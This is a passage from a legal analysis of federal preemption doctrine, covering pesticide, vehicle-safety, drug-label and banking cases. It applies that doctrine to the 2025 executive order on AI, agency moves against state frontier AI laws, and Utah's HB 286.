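A plaintiff can no longer match a broad state duty with a broad federal one after the agency has decided the specific question. As a fallback, *Bates* had also relied on the presumption against preemption, which the *Durnell* majority did not mention. FIFRA still lets states regulate the sale and use of pesticides, so Missouri could ban Roundup even though it can't require a cancer warning on it.

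In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, Ebner (2026) welcomed the ruling and wrote that it effectively ends every unresolved failure-to-warn suit over Roundup. Experts quoted in WPLN's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* were more cautious, saying a decision for the company could significantly narrow its liability in tens of thousands of cases. Some users may still be paid through a $7.25 billion class settlement, which had a judge's preliminary approval in July, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026).

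### A developer that ignores its own framework

Suppose Congress requires large AI developers to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The law also bars states from imposing requirements on catastrophic risk "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In its framework, one developer promises to test every new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and to hold back any model above a set threshold until certain safeguards are in place. No federal official has reviewed the framework. The developer rushes out a model without running the test, and criminals use it to attack a hospital, as in the earlier example.

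| State action | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The state copies the federal duty into its own law and fines the developer | Survives | *Bates* lets states penalize breaches of a federal rule |
| The hospital sues over a careless release, citing the skipped test | Probably survives | The duty of care is older than the federal law, and the developer broke both |
| A business customer sues because the developer promised in its contract to follow the framework | Probably survives | The developer chose to make the promise |
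| The hospital sues because the framework should have required more tests | Probably preempted | This would add to the federal duty |
| The hospital sues because the developer told a federal agency that it had run the test | Probably preempted | *Buckman* |

The state's fine is more likely to be preempted if Congress reserves enforcement to the federal government, as it did for medical devices. The developer could then cite *Buckman* and argue that the state was enforcing a federal statute. The hospital could answer that argument more easily because it relies on an ordinary duty of care.

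The hospital would still have to prove that the skipped test caused its losses, by showing that the test would have exposed the danger and that the promised safeguards would have stopped the attack. Because the framework is public, the hospital could identify the broken promise more easily than the Sprint Fidelis patients could identify a confidential specification. But records of what the developer tested would probably be private, so a court as strict as the Eighth Circuit might dismiss the case before the hospital saw them.

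If a federal agency had approved the framework, or had formally decided that a shorter test was enough, the developer could argue under *Durnell* that the agency's decision was now the federal requirement. A state jury could not then demand the longer test. Federal review might well improve the framework, but it would leave less room for state lawsuits.

State remedies can make obeying a federal rule cheaper than breaking it. Suppose the developer saves $500,000 by skipping the test, and the federal government has a 10% chance of catching it and imposing a $1 million fine. The expected fine is only $100,000, so the developer saves money by breaking the rule. If three states can each impose the same fine and each has a 20% chance of doing so, the expected total rises to $700,000, which is more than the test costs. If the developer also had to pay the hospital damages, a violation would cost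 even more.

State remedies would not make the developer test for a danger that its framework left out. Parallel claims could also weaken later frameworks, because a company that must pay for broken promises has a reason to promise less. Congress could limit that effect by writing specific minimum commitments into the law, which would also give states something definite to enforce. Under the clause in this example, Illinois could fine a developer for departing from its framework, but it probably could not keep requiring annual independent audits unless Congress required them too.

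## Checking for preemption that the statute does not state: airbags and drug labels

Courts can infer a limit on state rules that the federal law does not state, as *Crosby* showed with the Burma sanctions. They can do so even if the law has a savings clause that seems to protect lawsuits. After reading the clauses, a reader still has to find out why the federal government went no further than it did.

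### *Geier*: a choice the government meant to protect

In 1992 Alexis Geier crashed her 1987 Honda Accord into a tree and was seriously injured. She was wearing her seat belt, but the car had no airbag. She and her parents sued Honda under District of Columbia law, arguing that a safe design would have included an airbag.

The federal car safety law's preemption clause barred any state "safety standard" that was "not identical" to the federal standard for the same aspect of performance. Its savings clause provided that compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law" (judge-made law). Anyone who read only those two clauses would have expected the suit to go ahead.

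The U.S. Supreme Court ended the lawsuit by five votes to four in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Justice Stephen Breyer accepted that the savings clause exempted lawsuits from the preemption clause, since Congress must have expected some to survive. But he read the savings clause as otherwise doing little more than stopping companies from using compliance as an automatic defense. It did not protect a suit that conflicted with the federal standard itself.

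He found the conflict in the Department of Transportation's reasons for its 1984 standard. The department wanted cars to have passive restraints, which work without any action by the occupants, because it estimated that only 12.5% of front-seat passengers buckled their belts. Manufacturers could choose between airbags, automatic seat belts and other devices. The department decided against requiring airbags in every car because they would add about $320 to the price of a car, cost about $800 to replace and could injure children, and many people distrusted them. In the early 1970s, the department had let manufacturers install a device that kept a car from starting until the occupants buckled up, and the public hated it so much that Congress intervened. This time the department wanted a mix of devices, so that it could compare them and the public could get used to them. It also wanted to phase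 in passive restraints gradually, starting with 10% of each company's 1987 cars and reaching all new cars after September 1, 1989.

If Honda had a duty to put an airbag in Geier's car, every manufacturer had the same duty for every similar car it sold in the District. Breyer assumed that companies would obey such a duty rather than pay damages. On that assumption, the suit would have replaced both the mix of restraint devices and their gradual introduction with an immediate airbag requirement. By contrast, he said, a federal brake standard that set only minimum requirements would not block a suit over a car's lack of antilock brakes.

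Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, joined by Justices David Souter, Clarence Thomas and Ruth Bader Ginsburg. He pointed out that the statute defined a safety standard as a "minimum standard" and that the department had counted each car with an airbag as 1.5 cars toward a company's quota. An agency afraid of too many airbags would be unlikely to have offered that bonus. Breyer replied that the danger to the mix was too few airbags, since manufacturers had planned to meet an earlier rule almost entirely with automatic belts. That reply supports Geier's case at least as much as Honda's, because lawsuits would have pushed companies to install more airbags.

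Stevens also doubted that lawsuits could have disrupted the schedule. The risk of being sued had not persuaded any company to put airbags in a substantial share of its cars before 1984, and the phase-in was over before Geier had her accident. The states also had no warning, because the standard did not mention preemption. Long after writing the standard, the government told the Court in a brief that suits like Geier's would obstruct it, and the majority gave that brief some weight.

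Stevens made the stronger practical argument, but the majority's rule still governs, so an ordinary savings clause doesn't protect a lawsuit that would upset a deliberate federal compromise. Breyer accepted that Congress could write a statute that tolerates such conflicts, but he found no sign that it had done so here.

### Propeller guards and middle seats

Two years later, in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine*, the Supreme Court considered whether a decision not to regulate could have the same effect as the airbag rule. Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a ski boat in 1995, and the propeller of its outboard motor killed her. Her husband sued the manufacturer, Mercury Marine, over the lack of a propeller guard. The boating law's preemption clause did not bar the suit, but the Coast Guard, which sets safety standards for recreational boats, had decided in 1990 not to require guards. An advisory group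 had studied the question for 18 months and found that guards might prevent cuts but cause more blunt injuries, that they slowed boats down, and that no single design fitted every boat.

Mercury Marine argued that this decision amounted to a federal policy against guards, but all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. The Coast Guard had concluded only that its data did not meet the strict criteria for a national rule, which left the law on propeller guards as it had been before the study. It had not decided that guards were unsafe or that states should not regulate them. A jury could still find that this motor, on this kind of boat, should have had one.

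But the Court repeated an earlier statement that a decision not to regulate may imply "an authoritative federal determination that the area is best left unregulated", and would then preempt state law as much as a rule would. The Coast Guard's explanation did not imply such a determination.

The Court's next seat belt case looked much more like *Geier*. In 2002 another vehicle hit the Williamson family's 1993 Mazda minivan head-on. Thanh Williamson, in a rear aisle seat with only a lap belt, died, while two relatives wearing lap-and-shoulder belts survived. The 1989 version of the same federal standard let manufacturers install either kind of belt in rear middle and aisle seats. California's courts threw out the family's suit because a verdict against Mazda would take away its choice of belts, as a verdict for Geier would have taken away Honda's choice of restraints.

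The Supreme Court reversed without dissent in *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America* (2011). Breyer again wrote the opinion, and he asked whether preserving manufacturers' choice of belt was "a significant regulatory objective". The department thought shoulder belts would make passengers safer, and it encouraged companies to fit them in seats beside aisles where they could. It had not feared a public backlash against them and had no interest in a mix of belt types. It had declined to require them mainly because they cost too much for the benefit. Breyer refused to infer a ceiling on state rules from that decision, because most federal safety rules involve some judgment about cost, and treating each one as a ceiling would leave almost no minimum standards.

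Justice Sonia Sotomayor added that a federal rule offering companies several ways to comply conflicts with state law only if the government's aim depends on companies remaining free to choose among them.

### Why one drug maker pays and another does not

Federal law has no express preemption clause for prescription drugs, so manufacturers facing lawsuits have had to rely on implied conflict preemption. The manufacturer lost the first of three major cases.

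In April 2000 a physician assistant treated Diana Levine, a professional musician, for migraine nausea by injecting Phenergan, a drug made by Wyeth, directly into a vein. The drug reached an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her hand and then her forearm. Giving the drug through a drip would have removed nearly all of the risk. The label warned about gangrene but not specifically about injecting the drug directly into a vein. A Vermont jury awarded Levine $7.4 million, which the trial court reduced because she had already settled with the clinic.

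In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), Wyeth argued that it could not have changed a label FDA had approved, and that a jury should not second-guess the agency. Six Supreme Court justices ruled for Levine, upholding a decision in which Vermont's highest court had called the federal labeling requirements "a floor, not a ceiling". An FDA rule allows a brand-name manufacturer to strengthen a warning first and get approval afterwards, and nothing showed that the agency would have rejected a stronger warning. The majority also held that a manufacturer is responsible for its label at all times, and it gave no weight to FDA's 2006 statement that federal law preempted lawsuits like Levine's.

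That description was plausible because the trial judge had found that FDA paid no more than passing attention to the danger of injecting Phenergan this way, so the jury's verdict did not upset any balance the agency had struck. At the Supreme Court, Justice Breyer suggested in a separate opinion that FDA could issue specific regulations stating when a label is "a ceiling as well as a floor". An approved pesticide label already has that effect after *Durnell*, but the Court in that case was applying an express preemption clause.

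In 2001 and 2002, doctors prescribed Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy Reglan, a brand-name medicine for digestive problems, and their pharmacists gave them the generic version, metoclopramide. After several years of taking it, both women developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe and often irreversible movement disorder. Studies have found the disorder in up to 29% of patients who take the drug for several years. Both women sued the generic manufacturers for failing to warn them adequately.

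Patients suing generic drug manufacturers lost by five votes to four in the Supreme Court's *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011). Since 1984, a company has been able to sell a generic drug without repeating the original clinical trials if it shows that its product is equivalent to the brand-name drug, but it must use the same label. FDA told the Court that generic manufacturers could not use the rule that had let Wyeth strengthen a warning before FDA approved the change. Federal law therefore barred the companies from adding the stronger warning that state law required.

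The patients answered that the companies could at least have asked FDA to get the brand-name label changed. Thomas, who wrote the majority opinion, said this was not enough, because the test is whether a company "could independently do under federal law what state law requires of it". If asking for help counted, he reasoned, a company could also ask Congress to amend the statute, and state and federal law would almost never conflict. The government had supported the patients. The majority accepted FDA's reading of its own labeling rules but rejected the government's view that the suits could continue.

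Mensing would probably have had a case if her pharmacist had given her Reglan. The drug and its warning would have been the same, but Reglan's manufacturer could have strengthened the label on its own. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group critical of the ruling, called the stories in *Wyeth* and *PLIVA* nearly identical. Thomas acknowledged that the difference would make little sense to the patients, but he attributed it to the separate rules Congress had written for brand-name and generic manufacturers. The rule for generics helps keep them cheap, but it also leaves the people who take them without a claim for an inadequate warning.

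| | Brand-name manufacturer | Generic manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Federal duty on the label | Keep it accurate and adequate | Keep it the same as the brand's |
| Can it strengthen a warning by itself? | Yes, with FDA review afterwards | No |
| Can a patient sue over a weak warning? | Usually | No |

Two years later, in *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co., Inc. v. Bartlett*, the Supreme Court blocked the most obvious way around *PLIVA*, suing over the drug's design. Karen Bartlett had taken a generic painkiller, sulindac, and a severe reaction left her disfigured and nearly blind. According to the Court, the label did not specifically mention that reaction at the time. A jury found the drug's design defective and awarded her more than $21 million. But Mutual could not redesign the drug, because a generic must have the same active ingredient as the original. The only other way to make it safer was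 to strengthen the warning, which federal law also prohibited.

A lower court had upheld the award because Mutual could have obeyed both laws by taking sulindac off the market. Five justices disagreed, holding that a company "is not required to cease acting altogether in order to avoid liability" (quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2013). Otherwise nearly every conflict would disappear, since a company can always stop selling. The majority left open whether a state could make manufacturers pay for injuries without claiming they had broken any duty. Sotomayor objected in dissent that the Court had left "a seriously injured customer without any remedy" (quoted in Singh, 2013, *Details*).

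### Doubts about inferring purposes

Thomas voted against preemption in *Geier* and wrote the opinion finding preemption in *PLIVA*. These positions are consistent because he objects only to preemption based on the government's purposes. In *Williamson* he agreed that the family could sue, but he thought the savings clause was enough to decide the case. He pointed out that the airbag and seat belt rules both gave manufacturers a choice, and that the majority had distinguished them only by asking how strongly officials had felt about that choice twenty years earlier. He wrote that the Constitution makes federal laws supreme, not "the unenacted hopes and dreams of the Department of Transportation".

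Thomas's view gained support in *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019). A company that wanted to mine uranium in Virginia argued that the state's ban on uranium mining interfered with the aims of the Atomic Energy Act. Six justices upheld the ban but split evenly over the reasons. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, warned against "piling inference upon inference about hidden legislative wishes", as The Regulatory Review reports. He argued that laws are compromises, and that a judge who enforces the purpose behind one may undo the bargain that got it passed. The Washington Legal Foundation (2019) saw this as a sign that two more justices might be joining Thomas in opposing obstacle preemption.

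Lower courts still have to follow *Geier* because three votes were not enough to overrule it. These three justices also do not always side with the states. Thomas's opinion in *PLIVA* and Kavanaugh's in *Durnell* both ended lawsuits by relying on what federal law required companies to do. If the three justices' view prevailed, a suit like Geier's would probably survive, but Mensing would still lose.

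### A balance or a minimum?

A reader can check for unstated preemption with two questions, taken in this order:

1. Could a company meet the state duty without breaking federal law or needing a federal agency's permission? If not, the state duty gives way, even if nobody in Washington intended that. *PLIVA* and *Bartlett* ended here.
2. If it could, did Congress or the agency choose a balance, or only set a minimum? A stricter state duty upsets a balance but merely adds to a minimum.

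Most of the evidence on the second question is in the government's explanation of why it didn't require more. Officials probably struck a balance if they thought a stricter rule would do harm or wanted companies to use several methods at once. If they lacked data or thought the extra safety too expensive, they probably set a minimum. Praise for companies that do more proves little, since the department encouraged both airbags and shoulder belts. The government's position in court is also an uncertain guide, because the justices ruled as it asked in all three vehicle cases but against it in *Wyeth* and *PLIVA*.

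Suppose Congress passes an AI transparency law that requires developers to publish frontier AI frameworks, deliberately lets each developer set its own safety level, and has no preemption clause. A developer could publish its framework and also meet a stricter state rule, so the first question would not be a problem for the state. The answer to the second would depend largely on why Congress left the level open. If Congress wrote in the statute's findings that nobody yet knows enough to set one, the law would resemble the Coast Guard's decision on propeller guards, and a state could set a level itself or let an injured hospital sue over a careless release. If Congress wrote instead that developers must remain free to try different safeguards so that better ones emerge, a developer could cite *Geier* against any state rule or verdict that demanded a particular safeguard. A savings clause like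 the one in the car safety law would not defeat that argument. State rules would be much safer from preemption if the statute called its duties a minimum and said that states may require more, even where that narrows a developer's choices.

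## When presidents and agencies try to displace state law on their own

The federal standard that defeated Alexis Geier's airbag suit came from the Department of Transportation, not from Congress. Agency regulations can preempt state law as fully as statutes, so a president who can't get a preemption bill through Congress may ask an agency to write a rule instead. That works only if Congress has already given the agency enough power.

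### Where an agency gets the power to preempt

The Supreme Court explained the limit in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had let telephone companies write off their equipment faster, which raised customers' charges in the short run. It then told state regulators to use the same method when setting prices for local calls, arguing that slower write-offs would frustrate its policy of encouraging competition.

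But the Communications Act denied the FCC power over telephone service within a state. The Court ruled for the states by five votes to two. It held that an agency can't displace state law "unless and until Congress confers power upon it". The state rules got in the way of the FCC's policy, but that didn't entitle the FCC to preempt them, because an agency that could preempt for that reason could override the limits Congress had set on it.

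Congress can give an agency the power to preempt state law without mentioning preemption. In 1982 the Supreme Court let the federal regulator of savings and loan associations displace a California rule on mortgages because Congress had given it broad authority over how those lenders operated. A federal AI law with no preemption clause could still lead to preemption if it gave an agency broad power to write rules for developers.

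Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, which gave agencies an advantage in disputes over how much power Congress had given them. In 2013 the Supreme Court applied this rule even to provisions that set the limits of an agency's own power. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now find the best reading themselves. They may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive, and Congress can expressly leave a decision to an agency.

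The end of *Chevron* affects preemption most when a court asks whether an agency has any authority over the subject. The Court was already reluctant to accept an agency's view on whether a particular state law conflicts with federal law, and it declined to accept FDA's in 2009.

### FDA's 2006 preamble

In December 2000, FDA proposed a rule on the content and layout of prescription drug labels and said the rule would not preempt state law. When FDA published the final rule in January 2006, it took the opposite position in the preamble, the explanatory text that accompanies a regulation but isn't part of it. FDA described its labeling requirements as both a floor and a ceiling, and argued that federal law preempted many lawsuits over inadequate warnings.

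Some judges accepted FDA's view. In 2006 a federal judge in Philadelphia deferred to the agency and dismissed a suit over the suicide of a woman who had been taking a generic antidepressant. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2008. The Supreme Court set that decision aside in March 2009, days after it ruled for Diana Levine in *Wyeth v. Levine*.

In *Wyeth*, the majority compared the state and federal duties for itself because Congress had not authorized FDA to preempt state law directly. It said an agency's account of how state law affects its work can still deserve some weight, depending on how thorough, consistent and persuasive the account is. FDA had given the states no chance to comment on its new position. The agency had long regarded lawsuits as a useful addition to its own oversight, and it did not adequately explain why it had changed its view. Congress had also known about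 such suits for decades without passing a preemption clause for prescription drugs.

The Court gave the government's brief in *Geier* some weight because the department had explained its reasons in 1984, but FDA had no such record on the warning Levine wanted. A preamble can help a court understand a federal decision, but the agency must have actually made one.

### The bank regulator's 2004 rules

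The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had a stronger case for displacing state law. National banks get their charters and lending powers from federal law, and the Supreme Court had held in 1996 that a state may not prevent or significantly interfere with their use of those powers.

In January 2004, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued two rules. The first displaced state laws that "obstruct, impair, or condition" a national bank's lending, listing examples such as laws on licensing, disclosures and loan terms. It exempted national banks from much of the legislation several states had recently passed against abusive mortgages. The second stopped states from enforcing even the laws that still applied to those banks, unless federal law allowed it.

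The first Supreme Court case of the period concerned a related OCC rule from 2001, which treated a national bank's subsidiaries like the bank itself. Michigan wanted to keep licensing and inspecting Wachovia Mortgage, a national bank's state-chartered subsidiary. In *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007), five justices ruled for the bank. They relied on the National Bank Act and said the rule merely confirmed what the statute already meant, so they did not have to decide how much deference OCC deserved. The three dissenters saw nothing in the Act that freed a state-chartered company from state law.

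The Supreme Court struck down much of OCC's enforcement rule in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009). New York's attorney general had asked several national banks for lending records to check whether they were breaking the state's fair-lending law. OCC and a banking group sued to stop him. Federal law gives OCC "visitorial powers" over national banks, an old term for a government's right to inspect a corporation's affairs. OCC claimed that these powers included the right to sue a bank for breaking state law.

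Five justices found this reading unreasonable, even under *Chevron*. New York could sue a bank in court to enforce a law that federal law did not preempt, but it could not demand the bank's records on the attorney general's own authority, because that would be inspection. A state that can sue but not inspect may have trouble finding out whom to sue, and this would also apply to a state trying to enforce AI safety duties.

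Congress cut back OCC's preemption power in 2010. In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the 2010 statute to a New York law that makes banks pay at least 2% interest on money that mortgage borrowers set aside for taxes and insurance. OCC's 2004 list had covered such accounts, but the unanimous Court did not rely on it. An appeals court had ruled for the bank, reasoning that a state may not control a federal banking power, however slight the effect. The justices sent the case back so that the court could compare it with earlier cases and judge how much the New York law interfered in practice.

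### Net neutrality: giving up power and trying to preempt anyway

Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful websites or charging them for faster delivery. The FCC adopted strong rules in 2015 after classifying broadband as a telecommunications service, which it has wide power to regulate. In December 2017 it voted to reclassify broadband as an "information service", repeal the rules and bar states from imposing their own.

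In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal but struck down the ban on state rules by two votes to one. By reclassifying broadband, the FCC had given up the authority it could have used to impose net neutrality itself. The court held that in an area where the agency can't regulate, it "equally lacks the power to preempt state law". The dissenting judge thought that the FCC's power to choose the lighter classification implied a power to protect that choice from the states.

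The *Mozilla* court left open whether a particular state law might still conflict with the repeal. Internet providers argued that California's 2018 net neutrality law did, but they lost in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022). The Supreme Court had suggested in the propeller-guard case that a federal decision to leave a subject unregulated can sometimes preempt state law. But the Coast Guard had the power to require propeller guards, whereas the FCC no longer had the equivalent power over broadband, so its preference for light regulation could not displace California's law.

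The FCC brought back federal rules in 2024. In January 2025 another appeals court, citing *Loper Bright*, interpreted the statute for itself, concluded that broadband is an information service, and struck the rules down. Under *Chevron*, a court would probably have deferred to the FCC. The end of *Chevron* therefore removed a federal rule that would have applied nationwide, but it also made it harder for the FCC to regain the power it would need to preempt the states.

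California's net neutrality law has since come under pressure from another part of the government. Neenan (2026) reported in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* that the state accepted $1.4 billion in federal broadband money in November 2026. Consumer advocates and telecom lawyers had urged the state to refuse the money because they feared its conditions would in effect nullify the law. California said it still wanted to enforce the law, but the agency that distributes the money was not persuaded, according to Neenan's *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (2026).

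### The December 2025 order: lawsuits and a list

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, about five months after the Senate removed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and told federal officials to act against the most "onerous" state laws until Congress passed one.

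An executive order directs the president's own officials. The AI executive order did not and could not preempt any state AI law, as Bullock (2025) explained in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the research institute LawAI. A leaked draft of the order criticized California's SB 53 by name, but the signed version singled out only a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Bullock thought this change reduced the chance that officials would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

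Trump's first instruction was for the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws. The department can already go to court, but it needs a legal ground for each case. The order suggested that state laws might unconstitutionally interfere with interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations might preempt them. Bullock expected the preemption argument to achieve little because there was hardly any federal AI regulation for state laws to conflict with. Companies with a good preemption claim could also have sued on their own.

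The Justice Department created the task force in a memo of January 9, 2026, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. In April it moved to join a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law. The department based its case on the Constitution's equal protection guarantee and did not mention the task force in its announcement, as the law firm Jenner & Block noted in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Colorado replaced the law on May 14, before any court had ruled.

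The department supported xAI again in August, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Neither case was about frontier risk. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) still listed a court ruling from the task force's work as something to watch for.

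The second instruction went to the Commerce Department, which had until March 11, 2026 to publish a list of onerous state laws. Trump told it to include any that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information, a description that officials could apply to SB 53. The list would have no legal force, but states on it would lose access to some broadband money, and the FCC's deadline runs from the day it is published. Jenner & Block found that the department had missed its deadline and still had not released a list after the Justice Department's April filing. Broadband Breakfast's November account of the main federal moves against state AI laws doesn't mention one.

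### Broadband money and other grants

Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program in 2021 with $42.45 billion to extend internet service. About $21 billion may be left over after states pay for construction. The order bars states with a listed AI law from receiving any of this "non-deployment" money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

It is unclear how much of this federal law allows. Congress set a formula for dividing the money among the states and did not mention AI laws. The order connects the two by asserting that a patchwork of AI rules threatens broadband networks and the applications that rely on them. Bullock found that hard to take seriously, since a law requiring AI companies to publish safety plans has no obvious effect on laying cable.

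Bullock pointed to a similar case that the states had won. The Department of Transportation had tried to make help with immigration enforcement a condition of its grants. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the department had exceeded its powers, acted arbitrarily and violated the constitutional limits on federal spending conditions.

States would have a harder time challenging decisions under BEAD. Congress exempted those decisions from the general law that forbids arbitrary agency action, and suits under the BEAD statute can succeed only on narrow grounds such as fraud or misconduct. States could try to avoid that standard by arguing that the agency had gone beyond its powers altogether. Bullock saw some reason to think they had at least a decent chance of winning, though he said nobody could know for sure.

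The money has been slow to reach any state, whatever its AI laws. At a June hearing, the head of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, promised guidance "this summer," according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In September the agency set aside part of the money for homes and businesses still without service but said further guidance would have to wait, as Neenan reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). By the end of that month, senators from both parties were pressing for the rest of the guidance, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). Without a list or full guidance, a state could not tell whether its AI law would cost it any funding.

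Trump also told every agency to review its discretionary grants, which make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion that the federal government gives state and local governments each year. Agencies were to consider limiting grants to states that had no conflicting AI law or agreed not to enforce it while receiving the money. The legal basis would differ from grant to grant. The order set no deadline for the review, so states can remain under threat for years without a decision to challenge in court.

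### The FCC and FTC proceedings

The FCC proceeding targets laws like SB 53 most directly. The order requires the FCC's chairman to start a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The standard would preempt conflicting state laws, so even a weak one could displace stronger state duties.

The FCC would first have to show that Congress gave it power over AI developers. The Communications Act lets it regulate telecommunications services, and an AI model isn't one. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption whom Bullock quotes, called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility". After *Loper Bright*, the FCC could not rely on a creative reading of an old statute merely because the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court also expects clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims power over a question of great economic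 and political importance.

*Mozilla* makes the FCC's position look even weaker, because the agency had regulated broadband before trying to preempt the states in that case, whereas it has never regulated the development of AI. The FCC's 90-day deadline also starts only when Commerce publishes the list, so Commerce's delay has given the FCC a reason to wait.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further. Federal law lets it act against deceptive business practices, and Trump told it to explain when that power preempts state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement and asked for comments by the end of the month, as Arnold & Porter (2026) reported. According to the law firm Steptoe, the FTC's theory is that a company may deceive consumers by deliberately steering a model's answers away from what they reasonably expect, even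 to comply with state law. A state law that required such steering would then conflict with the federal ban on deception.

This is a conflict argument, so the FTC doesn't need an express power to preempt, but it does need a real conflict, which a policy statement can't create. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, told the FTC that companies don't deceive anyone merely by complying with state AI laws. Bullock made a similar point about Colorado's original law, which banned only discrimination that was already unlawful and did not require a model to produce false output. He also knew of no case in which the FTC had used its deception power to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

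Colorado repealed the targeted provision before the FTC published its proposal, according to Stateline. The theory also has little bearing on frontier laws such as SB 53, which requires developers to publish information about their models but doesn't specify what answers a model should give.

### Utah's frontier bill

The administration used none of these tools in its most visible success against a state frontier AI proposal, Utah's HB 286. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, introduced the bill in January 2026. It closely resembled SB 53, with the same size thresholds and incident-reporting deadline, but it also required child protection plans for popular chatbots that minors were likely to use.

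On February 12 the White House sent the state senate's majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calling the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. The memo cited no federal law and did not mention broadband money or a lawsuit. The state senator backing the bill said the White House had national security concerns, but he did not explain them when KUER (2026), a Utah radio station, asked.

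Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says that the bill died in the state senate. The legislative histories kept by the Better Utah Institute and BillTrack50 (2026) show that it never got there:

| Date in 2026 | What happened to HB 286 |
|---|---|
| January 27 | A House committee backed it, 8 to 0 |
| February 5 | The House "circled" it, which means setting it aside during floor debate |
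| February 12 | The White House sent its memo |
| March 3 | The House returned it to the Rules Committee |
| March 6 | The House filed it with the bills that had not passed |

The dates complicate the claim that the memo killed the bill. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) puts the memo a few days before the House set the bill aside, but the record puts it a week after. The White House may still have influenced the House's decision. According to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, White House officials had spent weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill and telling him that no change would satisfy them.

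Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reports that a supporter of the bill blamed the memo for creating enough confusion "to doom it". The House speaker said he understood the administration's concerns and that lawmakers would keep studying the proposal. The White House probably helped stop a bill that was already in trouble, though nobody can say whether it would otherwise have passed.

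### Little legal force, some practical effect

EPIC's director, Alan Butler, has argued since the week of the signing that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right on the law, and a year of results supports him. The Justice Department joined a case that ended without a ruling, the FTC proposed a statement about a provision that no longer existed, and the FCC's deadline depended on a list that Commerce was late to publish.

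But even an unlawful threat can influence states. Bullock thought the funding provisions had the most potential to affect state legislation, because the prospect of losing money for years might discourage a state that would eventually win in court. He cited an argument by Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry that smaller conservative states with large rural populations need broadband money, while California and New York can afford to go without it. Republican lawmakers also have political reasons to avoid a fight with a Republican president.

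Events in 2026 mostly fit that prediction. In Florida, the state senate passed an AI bill that Governor Ron DeSantis supported, but the House speaker refused to bring it up and said he agreed with the White House about state AI laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later in the same month as the order, and Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring audits. Colorado, which Democrats control, weakened its law, but federal pressure may have mattered less there than it seems, because the state's Democratic governor had long disliked the law and had supported federal preemption to get rid of it.

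None of this shows that money motivated Republican states. Utah's leaders may have deferred to the White House out of party loyalty or because they agreed with it. But in March, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They pointed out that the order made an exception for child safety. However, that exception covers only the legislation the White House was to recommend to Congress, not the lawsuits or funding conditions.

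It is also easier to pressure a legislature into dropping a bill than into repealing a law, because a bill can die without any action, while repeal takes a majority vote. But a dropped bill can come back. In June, Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he will be in the Utah Senate when it meets in 2027.

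## Constitutional limits on state AI disclosure rules that apply without any preemption

A state loses nothing to a federal ceiling if courts would have struck down its rule anyway. Even if Congress never preempts state rules, two parts of the Constitution limit what states can demand of AI developers. The First Amendment restricts how far a government can force a company to speak, which is a serious concern for laws that consist mostly of disclosure requirements. The Commerce Clause restricts how far one state can burden interstate trade.

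### Three tests for forced disclosure

The First Amendment protects companies' right to stay silent as well as their right to speak. But many ordinary consumer protection laws require companies to disclose information, so courts apply different tests to different kinds of disclosure.

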